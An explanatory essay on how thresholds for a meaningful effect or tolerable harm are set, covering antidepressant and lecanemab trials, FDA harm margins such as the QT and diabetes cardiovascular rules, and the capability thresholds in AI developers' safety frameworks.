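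Researchers can also ask people how much benefit would make up for a treatment's burdens. This amount is called the *smallest worthwhile difference*. In *Estimating the smallest worthwhile difference of antidepressants*, Sahker, Furukawa and colleagues described depression and the drugs' side effects, costs and inconveniences to 935 people in Britain and the United States. They explained that about 30 people in 100 improve substantially within two months without treatment. Then they asked each person whether the drugs would be worth taking at a higher success rate, and adjusted the rate until the answer changed.

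The main group of interest was people with moderate to severe symptoms who were not in treatment. Half of them wanted at least 20 extra successes per 100 people. Antidepressants provide about 15, which was enough for one person in three. The median of 20 extra successes excludes 20 people who would have refused even a drug that worked for everyone, and including them raises it to 25. The middle half of answers ran from 10 to 30, so any single minimum would misrepresent most of the group.

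### Antidepressants and the 3-point criterion

Most antidepressant trials use the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates 17 symptoms for a total of 0 to 52 points. In 2004 NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, proposed a criterion for clinical significance. A drug had to beat placebo by at least 3 points or half a standard deviation, according to *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*.

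The drugs fall short of that on average. *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale*, a meta-analysis, estimates their advantage at 2.07 Hamilton points (confidence interval 1.76 to 2.37). *Against the stream*, which is critical of antidepressants, cites pooled estimates between 1.80 and 2.55 from analyses that include unpublished trials. Much like Company A's painkiller, antidepressants therefore have a real benefit, but the average benefit is almost certainly below the stated minimum.

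Moncrieff (2014), in *Continuing the antidepressant debate*, complains that NICE never explained why it set the minimum at 3 points. Moncrieff and Kirsch (2015), in *Empirically derived criteria cast doubt on the clinical significance of antidepressant-placebo differences*, propose basing the minimum on clinicians' overall ratings of improvement. A 3-point change on the Hamilton scale corresponded to a rating of "no change", and a 7-point change to "minimally improved". *Estimates of the minimal important difference to evaluate the clinical significance* (2021) reviews several methods and finds values from 3 to 8 points, most plausibly 3 to 5. The drugs do better on a quality-of-life measure, where the minimum is about 5 points and the average effect is 3 to 5.

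Defenders of the drugs have good arguments against the 7-point criterion. Hieronymus, Jauhar and colleagues (2020), in *One (effect) size does not fit at all*, point out that most placebo groups finish a trial below 14 points. To beat them by 7, a drug would have to bring the average patient below 7 points within six or eight weeks, and a score that low counts as remission. Healthy volunteers score about 3. The study behind the criterion also described minimal improvement as a drop of 25% to 35% from the patient's starting score. A 7-point drop is 25% for someone who starts at 28, but most trial participants start well below that, so a 25% drop for them is less than 7 points.

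Hieronymus and colleagues also object to the Hamilton total because it includes stomach and sexual problems, which antidepressants can cause. In pooled data from 6,669 adults, the drugs' advantage was 0.27 standard deviations on the total and 0.40 on depressed mood alone.

These objections seriously weaken the case for the 7-point criterion, but they do less to show that the drugs meet NICE's, since even an effect size of 0.40 is below NICE's threshold of half a standard deviation. In *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, Kirsch concedes that NICE's criterion is arbitrary, but says the same of the 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance and the usual definition of remission.

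Wadoo, Khan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?* that antidepressants work about as well as several widely accepted drugs in general medicine. If so, anyone who rejects antidepressants for their small average effect should be willing to reject those drugs too. But we can't infer from this comparison how large an effect should be, and the other drugs may have different side effects or prevent worse outcomes.

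### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, like the earlier drug aducanumab, is an antibody that removes the protein amyloid from the brain. Its main trial enrolled about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease and lasted 18 months. The outcome was CDR-SB, a dementia scale from 0 to 18 on which higher scores are worse. *Clinical Progression on CDR-SB* explains that a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient, then rates six areas such as memory, hobbies and personal care.

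Hazan, Salemme and colleagues (2026) report in *How should the results of Alzheimer's disease treatment trials be communicated* that patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on CDR-SB, compared with 1.66 on placebo. The difference was 0.45 points, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.67. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2025 review, gives a minimal important difference of about 1 to 2 points, so the whole interval lies below that range. The drug's advantage on ADAS-Cog was 1.44 points, which would also fall short of the 2-point minimum in Abellan and colleagues' example, although that example covers only 24 weeks. Lecanemab had the statistically significant effect on CDR-SB that approval commonly requires, and the United States and Japan approved it in 2023.

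Supporters point out that 0.45 points is 27% of the decline in the placebo group. *Disease-modifying therapy with lecanemab for early Alzheimer's dementia*, a 2025 article from Germany, argues for comparing it with the average starting score of 3.2 rather than the full 18-point scale, which makes it 14% instead of 2.5%. *Clinical meaningfulness of anti‐amyloid therapies in early Alzheimer's disease* notes that half a point can separate slight forgetfulness from memory loss that interferes with daily life, but warns that the average doesn't show that every patient benefits.

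Others convert the difference into time. The lecanemab group took 18 months to decline as far as the placebo group had in 11.4, so the drug is said to have saved 6.6 months. Hazan and colleagues warn that families may picture six more months of driving or living independently, when the change over six months at this stage may be hard to notice. The estimate also depends on the comparison group, because the same difference in points converts to more time if untreated patients decline more slowly. After 36 months of treatment, comparisons with two groups of untreated patients gave estimates of 6.8 and 8.9 months saved.

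The best argument for accepting a small difference is that it may grow. If lecanemab slows the disease itself, patients could keep their advantage into the later stages, when it might mean a few more months of independence. If it only relieves symptoms, the treated and untreated groups will eventually converge. Researchers could test this by giving some patients the drug later than others, but Hazan and colleagues say no such randomized data exist for this class of drugs.

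A 2026 systematic review by Cochrane was much less favorable. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review* reports that the review covered 17 trials of amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants. The reviewers called the effects on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months "trivial" and found a probable small increase in the risk of brain swelling. They assessed the whole class of drugs, so a supporter of lecanemab could accept the average result and still think lecanemab is better than the rest.

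The public is divided as well. *Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab* (Tajika, Omae and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 658 people in Japan. Respondents learned about the drug's burdens, which include an infusion every two weeks, regular brain scans and a risk of swelling or small bleeds in the brain. They also learned that 50 in 100 patients keep their cognitive function for a year without treatment. Lecanemab raises that to about 58, but the median respondent wanted 65.

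Tajika and colleagues counted people as more or less satisfied with the drug if they would accept a benefit to 10 extra patients or fewer. These people made up 48% of those who would consider the drug for themselves or a family member, and 39% of everyone surveyed. They included 107 people who would accept the drug even if it did nothing. When the researchers asked such people why, most spoke of hope, and others said they feared dementia or burdening their families.

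### One patient and the average of many

Both disputes come partly from using a threshold for one patient to judge the difference between two groups. The proposed minimum of 1 to 2 points on CDR-SB reflects how much an individual must decline before others notice. But the average patient on placebo declined by only 1.66 points. A drug would have to prevent 60% of that decline to beat placebo by 1 point, and to beat it by 2 points it would have to make patients better than when they started.

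The threshold for an individual has been confused with the threshold for a difference between groups from the start. Jaeschke and colleagues offered their results for interpreting both individual and group scores. According to a later account quoted by Flood and colleagues, the FDA suggested in a 2006 draft that the threshold for an individual should be higher than the smallest meaningful difference between groups.

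Some critics make a cruder version of the mistake by comparing an average effect with the smallest possible change in one patient's score. *Treatments for Alzheimer's and the declaration of Helsinki* calls lecanemab's effect meaningless because 0.45 is less than 0.5, the smallest step on the scale. But an average can be smaller than that step. If 45 patients in 100 each did a full point better and the rest did no better, the average benefit would be 0.45.

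Very different drugs can have the same average effect. Suppose patients care only about improvements of 5 points or more. One drug improves everyone's score by 2 points, and another improves the scores of 20% of patients by 10 points and does nothing for the rest. Both have an average effect of 2 points, but only the second gives anyone an improvement they care about.

Antidepressants may resemble the second drug. *The Case for Antidepressants in 2022* describes an analysis by Stone and colleagues of trials in the FDA's database, which found three patterns of response. Large responses, with an average drop of 16 Hamilton points, occurred in 24.5% of patients on the drugs and 9.6% on placebo. Minimal responses, averaging 1.7 points, occurred in 12.2% of patients on the drugs and 21.5% on placebo. The remaining patients improved by about 8.9 points on average. These figures imply an average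 advantage over placebo of about 1.7 points, even though about 15 more patients in every 100 had a large response on the drugs.

A small benefit for everyone would also move some patients into a higher category, so this doesn't prove that the drugs help a minority of patients a great deal. *Impact of chosen cutoff on response rate differences* gives an extreme case. If everyone on a drug improves by 50%, everyone on placebo improves by 49%, and a "response" means an improvement of at least 50%, the response rates are 100% and zero. An ordinary trial also can't show which patients the drug helped, because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo and nobody sees how they would have done on the other.

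If a drug helps all patients equally, its average effect is also its effect on each of them, so it is fair to judge the average by the threshold for an individual. To defend judging trials by individual thresholds, *How much change is enough?* compares a patient's likely outcomes with and without the treatment. Hieronymus and colleagues think antidepressants probably help some people much more than others. If so, they argue, no cut-off for the average makes sense, and doctors should try to identify the patients who benefit.

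A small average effect can also matter when many people take a drug. Suppose a million patients have a progressive disease, their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the worst 10% need full-time care. A drug that improves every score by 1 point would reduce that share to about 8.4%, so roughly 16,000 fewer people would need full-time care, even though hardly any of the million would notice a 1-point change. Wadoo and colleagues make a similar point about drugs that lower cardiovascular risk, whose benefits add up across a population but aren't guaranteed to any one patient.

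### Writing the number down

A one-point change in the minimal relevant effect can decide whether a drug looks promising. *Decision-making in drug development using a composite definition of success* (Saint-Hilary, Robert and Gasparini) adapts an example from a real decision about a depression drug. The authors found no consensus on the minimal relevant effect, so they chose 3 points on the Hamilton depression scale because nobody could dispute the value of a difference that large. After phase 2, the low dose had a 48% chance of reaching 3 points in the next trial. The paper suggests that a minimum of 2 points might suit a drug that patients take on top of another treatment, and with that minimum its formula gives about 71%. A company that chose between 2 and 3 after seeing the phase 2 results could more or less choose the decision it wanted.

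Publishing the number also lets outsiders challenge it. Moncrieff could object that NICE had never justified its 3-point criterion, and Hieronymus and colleagues could show that meeting a 7-point criterion would require almost universal remission. In 2009 NICE dropped the 3-point criterion from its guideline without stating a new one, but it still judged the average benefit of the most common antidepressants "unlikely to be of clinical importance". That judgment may well have been right, but readers couldn't tell how large a benefit would have changed it.

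## How do drug regulators set gates for harm?

Regulators also need a gate for harm. The *harm margin*, the counterpart of the minimal relevant effect, is the largest harmful effect they will tolerate.

If regulators looked only for statistically significant harm, small trials would rarely find any, and nearly every drug would pass. Regulators therefore reverse the burden of proof, as an equivalence test does, and require the data to *rule out* a harm as large as the margin:

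clear the drug only if estimate + *z* × standard error < harm margin.

The left-hand side is the upper bound of a confidence interval. A noisier trial has a larger standard error and therefore a higher upper bound, which makes it harder for the developer to pass the gate.

Fleming (2013), in *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials*, applies this reasoning to ezetimibe and simvastatin, a combination treatment for cholesterol. In one trial, patients on the treatment had 55% more cancers than patients on placebo. Two larger trials then found slightly fewer cancers but 34% more cancer deaths, with a confidence interval from a 2% decrease to an 84% increase. Peto and colleagues concluded that the three trials gave no credible evidence of an effect on cancer rates. Fleming replies that the data hadn't ruled out a large increase in cancer deaths, so the treatment needed further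 study. He doesn't claim that the treatment causes cancer. He thinks the first trial overstated the risk, because researchers who examine many outcomes tend to notice the ones that chance has exaggerated.

Drug approval trials are often poor at detecting harm. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* explains that these trials are designed mainly to prevent false claims of benefit, and that they often leave out the patients at highest risk. For example, the developers of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, largely excluded patients with heart disease, even though it is common among smokers. A later meta-analysis of 14 trials found a significant increase in serious heart problems.

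### Toxic doses in phase 1

The simplest gates for harm are in phase 1. Cancer researchers have traditionally looked for a tolerable dose with a "3+3" design, in which three patients start on a low dose. If none of them has a serious toxic reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one of them has such a reaction, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three reacts. The escalation ends if two patients react at the same dose.

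Nobody waits for statistical significance here. Two reactions among six patients are enough to stop, although the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 78%. But the rule also lets doses through on very little evidence. If a dose causes serious reactions in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of moving up from it is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵.

That is 91% when *p* is 10%, 49% when it is 30%, and still 17% when half of all patients would react. Patients' main protection is that doses start low and rise in small steps.

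Fleming describes a stricter check at the end of phase 1, when 15 to 25 patients receive the highest dose that seemed tolerable. If the true rate of a given reaction were 20%, the chance of seeing none in 17 patients would be 0.8¹⁷, or about 2.3%. Seventeen patients without the reaction therefore rule out a rate of 20%, with a risk of error below 2.5%. Ruling out a rate of 15% takes 23 patients without the reaction, and ruling out 5% takes 72. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a reaction in one patient in 1,000 would take about 3,700 patients, more than most phase 3 trials enroll.

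### Five milliseconds

Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. The delay lengthens the *QT interval* on an electrocardiogram and occasionally triggers torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that can kill. Several drugs have been withdrawn from the market for this reason. Trials hardly ever record torsade, even for drugs that cause it, so regulators use the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, as a warning sign.

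The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) is the American edition of a guideline from the ICH, a body through which drug regulators agree on common standards. It recommends a dedicated study for most new drugs, usually in healthy volunteers. It sets the level of concern at an average QTc increase of around 5 milliseconds, because drugs with an effect of that size or smaller don't appear to cause torsade. Drugs that increase it by more than 20 milliseconds are substantially more likely to cause an abnormal rhythm. The evidence on drugs between 5 and 20 milliseconds is inconclusive, though some seem to carry a risk.

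A drug passes the gate if the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval (*z* = 1.645) is below 10 milliseconds. Suppose the estimated effect is 4 milliseconds with a standard error of 3. The upper bound is then 4 + 1.645 × 3 = 8.9, and the drug passes. If the standard error is 4 instead, the upper bound is 10.6 and the drug fails, even though the estimated effect is the same.

The operating characteristics show how much precision matters. The table is for a single comparison between drug and placebo. In practice, researchers compare the two at several times after the dose and use the largest difference, which makes the rule somewhat stricter.

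| Standard error | Clears if the estimate is below | Chance of clearing: no effect | Chance of clearing: 5 ms effect | Chance of clearing: 10 ms effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 6.7 ms | Over 99.9% | 80% | 5% |
| 3 ms | 5.1 ms | 95% | 51% | 5% |
| 4 ms | 3.4 ms | 80% | 35% | 5% |

A drug that adds 10 milliseconds has a 5% chance of clearing however large the study is. A harmless drug almost always clears in a precise study but fails one time in five when the standard error is 4, so a company with a safe drug has good reason to pay for a more precise study. The table also helps to explain why the bound is 10 milliseconds when the concern starts at 5. With a standard error of 3, the estimate has to be below about 5 for the drug to clear. In a more precise study, with a standard error of 1, a drug could clear with an estimate of 8 milliseconds, which is well inside the inconclusive range.

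Reversing the burden of proof deals with noise, but it doesn't help if the study couldn't have detected the harm. If volunteers skip doses, or the recordings miss the hours when the drug is at its peak, the measured effect shrinks toward zero and the drug looks safe. The FDA therefore wants a *positive control*, in which some volunteers take a different drug that reliably lengthens the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study can't detect that effect, a finding of no effect from the new drug means little. The agency also recommends testing doses well above the usual maximum, if volunteers can tolerate them, because some patients will have unusually high levels of the drug in their blood.

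A drug that fails this gate can stay in development, but the company has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, especially in patients with heart failure or other risk factors. The FDA may still reject a drug that lengthens the interval substantially, particularly if it has no clear advantage over existing treatments.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *ICH E14 Clinical evaluation of QT/QTc interval prolongation and proarrhythmic potential* lists the guideline as current, alongside a set of questions and answers. A revised set took effect in August 2022, according to the EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022). Companies can now sometimes skip the dedicated study. Clario's *ECG evaluation in early clinical trials* quotes a revision that lets them estimate the effect from early trials instead, by relating the QT interval to the amount of drug in the blood. The upper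 bound must still be below 10 milliseconds at the highest drug level that patients are likely to reach. If the trial also tested levels far enough above that, it doesn't need a positive control.

### No worse than an older drug

In many trials the control group takes an older drug, often because it would be wrong to leave patients untreated. The new drug may be cheaper or easier to take, so the company only needs to show, in a *non-inferiority trial*, that it isn't much less effective. The feared effect is a loss of benefit, and the *non-inferiority margin* is the largest acceptable loss.

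Researchers derive this margin from the older drug's trials. Suppose an old painkiller beat placebo by 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 14. To be cautious, researchers assume its true benefit is only 6 points. A new drug that was 6 points worse might then be no better than placebo, so 6 is the widest margin at which a trial could show the new drug works at all. Statisticians call this margin M1. If the researchers want to preserve at least half of the older drug's benefit, they set a narrower margin, M2, of 3 points. Suppose also that the two drugs are equally good and the standard deviation is 30 points, as in the earlier painkiller examples. A trial with 90% power then needs about 525 patients per group to rule out a loss of 6 points, and about 2,100 to rule out a loss of 3.

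*Transitioning to active controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy* describes a trial that uses the same approach for heart attacks, strokes and deaths. It compares the diabetes drugs tirzepatide and dulaglutide. Dulaglutide had already proved better than placebo, and the researchers derived the margin from the lower bound of that benefit.

Regulators have disagreed about whether M2 should be a percentage of the older drug's benefit. EFSPI (2025), a federation of European drug industry statisticians, notes in comments on FDA guidance that a 2006 EMA guideline called such margins inappropriate. Percentage margins warrant caution because half of a large benefit may be far more than patients would willingly give up, and the percentage doesn't reflect what they get in return.

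The method also depends on the older drug working as well in the new trial as it did before. If patients in both groups forget their pills, the two drugs will look alike and the new one will pass. Fleming therefore wants researchers to set standards in advance for how a safety trial is run. For example, a trial might aim to lose track of no more than 2% of patients' outcomes and treat 10% as the limit. Even when trials are well run, the standard for new drugs can fall over time if each one is slightly worse than the one before it and then becomes the comparator for the next.

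A large trial can show that a drug is both inferior and non-inferior, as EFSPI notes. Fleming illustrates this with celecoxib, an arthritis painkiller. Two related drugs had left the market because drugs of this type seemed to cause heart attacks and strokes. Patients normally had about 10 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patient-years (for example, 1,000 patients followed for one year or 500 for two). Experts judged that more than 3 or 4 extra would be unacceptable, so the designers of a safety trial set the margin at a ratio of 1.333. If a trial recorded more than 1,000 events and found a 15% increase, the whole confidence interval would lie between 1 and 1.333. Celecoxib would then be worse than the older painkiller, but not unacceptably worse. This result is coherent, provided patients would accept a slightly higher risk in exchange for the drug's advantages.

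### The rosiglitazone dispute

The FDA's best-known harm margins were for diabetes drugs. Before 2008, a company could win approval for one by showing that it lowered blood sugar. Regier, Venkat and Close (2016), in *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*, explain that the trials typically lasted six months and often excluded people with heart disease, the leading cause of death in type 2 diabetes.

In 2007 a meta-analysis of more than 40 trials reported that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%, but the evidence was thin. The confidence interval for the increase ran from 3% to 98%. Fleming reports 86 heart attacks among 15,565 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,282 controls, so the raw rate was slightly lower on the drug. The increase appears only when researchers compare patients on the drug with controls in the same trial.

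Other findings added to the alarm. Among patients on muraglitazar, 1.47% died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% of controls (FDA, 2018). In another trial, more patients died under intensive blood sugar treatment than under standard treatment. Critics accused the FDA of failing to protect the public, and Congress investigated. Regier and colleagues report that in July 2008 the agency's advisers voted 14 to 2 in favor of requiring a long cardiovascular trial or equivalent evidence for every new diabetes drug.

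The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* followed in December 2008. Companies had to compare the rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes on the new drug with the rate in a control group. The next step depended on the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these two rates.

| Upper bound before approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data, usually from a large safety trial, before it applies |
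| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug but generally requires a later trial to rule out 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA may approve the drug, generally without a later trial |

The agency also wanted the estimate itself to be reassuring, so it would not accept an estimated increase of 50% even with an upper bound below 1.8. A trial would need about 460 events to produce that result, which would demonstrate serious harm.

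The 1.3 margin came from a judgment about how much harm was tolerable. Fleming explains that patients in such trials would have about 20 cardiovascular events per 1,000 patient-years. Better control of blood sugar helps prevent damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and experts thought this benefit justified up to 5 or 6 extra events. Six extra events would raise the total from 20 to 26, a ratio of 1.3. The margin for celecoxib was almost the same ratio, but it allowed only about half as many extra events because arthritis patients had a lower baseline risk.

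A ratio of 1.8 would mean 16 extra events, which nobody considered acceptable in the long run. The 1.8 limit was a screening gate that let patients have a promising drug while the company collected enough data for the stricter test.

### Why 122 and 611 events?

The precision of these trials depends on how many events occur, and only indirectly on how many patients enroll. With two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√events. If the drug truly causes no excess, then a 90% chance of ruling out the margin requires

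events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 1.28 from the 90% power. The natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588, which gives 122 events. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262, which gives 611. Zink, Chakravarty and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Cardiovascular Risk of Anti-Diabetic Therapies*, report the same two totals.

By Fleming's calculations, the estimated ratio had to be below about 1.26 to pass the first gate and below 1.11 to pass the second. A drug that truly raised the risk by 30% would pass the first gate 44% of the time, and one that raised it by 50% would pass 17% of the time. The second gate would stop 97.5% of drugs that raised the risk by 30%. A company could reach the 122 events needed for the first gate by following about 2,500 patients for two years, but the 611 needed for the second would take about 6,000 patients and five years.

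### What the trials found and cost

By 2018, eight drugs had completed trials under the rule, and none had increased the risk of these events. The trials also provided far better evidence than before. For three drugs, saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin, the FDA compared the new trials with the original applications, which contained only 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. Even if two groups of equal size had the same number of events, 40 events could have ruled out only increases in risk above 86%, and 18 events only increases above about 150%. The new trials recorded between 621 and 1,302 events, enough to rule out increases above 11% to 17% on the same assumption.

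Some drugs turned out to protect the heart. Regier and colleagues report that empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular events by 14% and liraglutide by 13%. The semaglutide trial was designed only to rule out a ratio of 1.8. According to Wiki Journal Club's *SUSTAIN 6*, 6.6% of patients on the drug had an event, compared with 8.9% on placebo, a ratio of 0.74 (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.95). *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* names six trials that found unexpected benefits.

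The trials also found harms they weren't designed to detect. Patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure more often. Canagliflozin nearly doubled the risk of amputation, according to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2020). A drug could therefore pass the gate for heart attacks and strokes and still be dangerous in another way.

Hirshberg and Katz, in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, put the cost of such trials at hundreds of millions of dollars. Both worked for AstraZeneca, which was funding one of the trials. The first six trials enrolled almost 50,000 patients, and Regier and colleagues warn that the expense was driving companies out of diabetes research. Zink and colleagues found no substantial delay between application and approval, but they didn't check whether companies were taking longer to apply.

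The ten experts Regier and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the trials were worthwhile. Nissen, a cardiologist who had helped shape the policy, wanted to keep it because diabetes is common and deadly and the drugs lacked good trials. Ratner thought the trials had revealed little about heart disease, despite the enormous expense and lost opportunities. Eckel argued that ordinary phase 2 and 3 trials would reveal any serious problem, but trials that recorded only 18 to 40 events would probably miss one unless the harm was very large.

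Rosiglitazone, the drug that prompted the FDA's cardiovascular safety rules for diabetes drugs, may have been safe. PowerPak's *Cardiovascular Outcome Trials (CVOTs)*, a course for health professionals, describes a later trial in which patients on rosiglitazone had about as many cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays as the controls, with a ratio of 0.99 and an upper confidence bound of 1.16. Critics called the trial too small and accused the company of altering data, but the FDA eventually exonerated the drug.

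### Why the FDA withdrew the rule

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out unacceptable cardiovascular risk, even if its earlier trials had raised no concern. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record 10 yes votes and 9 no votes. Most members wanted to replace the two-step system. Many supported a single gate before approval, such as an upper bound below 1.5, which would take about 256 events by the formula above. They also wanted trials to cover heart failure and kidney disease.

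The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020, and a Federal Register (2020) notice announced a draft to replace it. According to the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the main reasons were that no trial had found an increase in heart attacks or similar events, and that the advisers wanted further trials to depend on signs of risk in each drug's earlier data. The draft therefore recommends a minimum amount of experience with each drug, including 4,000 patient-years in phase 3 and at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, rather than a margin that every drug must meet.

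A run of good results was a sensible reason to reconsider an expensive rule, but eight drugs is a small sample. If 31% of new diabetes drugs were harmful, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the eight was. The eight drugs also came from only three classes, so their results were not fully independent. And the rule may have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs, which a count of completed trials wouldn't show.

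Under the draft, the FDA can still ask a company to rule out a particular level of risk, but only if something has raised concern first. At 20 events per 1,000 patient-years, 4,000 patient-years would produce about 80 events on the drug, and an equal control group would bring the total to about 160. Even if both groups had the same number of events, the upper bound would be about 1.36, above the old 1.3 margin. Most phase 3 patients are healthier than those in the cardiovascular trials, so the real number of events would probably be smaller and the upper bound higher.

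## How do AI safety frameworks define their thresholds?

AI safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities with some care, but they mostly don't specify how large an effect counts or how sure the developer must be. By contrast, the FDA's 2008 guidance on new diabetes drugs specified which harms a company had to count and how large an increase in them it had to rule out.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that every policy covered in its first edition, from August 2024, used capability thresholds.

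### Helping a novice make a weapon

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. Its lowest threshold for weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the *High* level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the *Critical* level creates a new kind of threat. A model is High for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Help is "counterfactual" only if the novices couldn't have got it from the tools available in 2021.

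Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage, so someone could estimate it, but the framework gives no figure for "severe".

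Suppose a trial finds that 2% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with the baseline tools and 5% complete it with the model. The model has added 3 percentage points to the success rate, multiplying it by 2.5. One evaluator could call that significant help because the rate more than doubled, while another could disagree because 95% of novices still failed. The wording of the three thresholds wouldn't settle the disagreement, and neither would a larger trial, because the evaluators already agree about the data.

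Anthropic's next threshold, which it revised in May 2026, is more specific. It concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Replacing a specialist is easier to picture than "significant help", but "could" might mean a 10% chance of success or a 90% chance, which are very different risks.

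Other thresholds concern what a model can do alone, so testing them doesn't require a control group. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole cyberattacks against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level.

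Two OpenAI documents describe different levels of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a financial figure at least a hundred times lower. Yet its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons use almost the same wording as the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds.

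OpenAI explains that the two documents serve different purposes and may define catastrophe differently. That is reasonable, but if OpenAI had calculated its capability thresholds from the harm it wanted to prevent, a hundredfold difference in that harm would probably have changed the thresholds.

### What is the comparison?

Several thresholds come with an explicit baseline. The table shows how some of them differ.

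| Threshold | What changes | Baseline | How much counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help for people with basic technical training | Not stated | "Significantly" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Need for a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | The model can stand in for the specialist |
| Anthropic, automated research | Rate of AI progress | Expected rate and fastest past rate without much help from AI | Twice as fast |
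| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Help for novices | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | Help for OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | A very good mid-career assistant for each |
| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | Time needed for a new generation of models | Equivalent progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time |

A fixed baseline prevents the slippage that can occur in non-inferiority trials, where each new drug is slightly worse than the one before. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, and each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.25. No model comes close to doubling its predecessor's rate, but after four models the rate is 4.9%, nearly two and a half times the 2021 baseline.

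However, an old baseline becomes harder to reproduce. A control group in 2026 would have to work without anything invented since 2021, including the AI-written answers that now appear in ordinary web searches. If the controls use those answers, the trial measures the new model's benefit over other recent AI, and will probably understate its benefit over 2021 tools, which is the quantity in OpenAI's threshold.

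Competitors can also affect how much protection a developer thinks it needs. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic can make a similar argument about *marginal risk*, the risk its models add to what others already impose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. The safeguards on a model that exceeds the 2021 baseline can therefore become weaker even if the baseline doesn't change.

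### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is its most precise. The company worries that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles.

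The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power to train their best models, and better methods make each unit of it three times as productive. Together these give a ninefold *effective scale-up*: the new models are as good as if developers had used nine times the computing power with the old methods. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Since each year multiplies the total by 9, the result is

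9 × 9 = 81,

and not 18. More generally, if progress runs at *k* times its normal rate, the scale-up in a year is 9 to the power *k*. An 18-fold year would correspond to a *k* of about 1.3, or progress about 30% faster than normal, and a 27-fold year to 50% faster. Neither is enough.

Anthropic adds that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Twice as much research work may produce less than twice as much progress, for instance if experiments have to wait for computing power.

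The ninefold year is only an illustration. In a 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic estimated the real figure at 35-fold a year, attributing a factor of 4.2 to computing power, 2.8 to better training methods and 3 to improvements made after the main training. Doubling that rate would mean a roughly 1,000-fold increase in a year. An 81-fold increase would be only 1.2 times the normal rate, so two evaluators who agreed on how fast AI had improved but used different baselines could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

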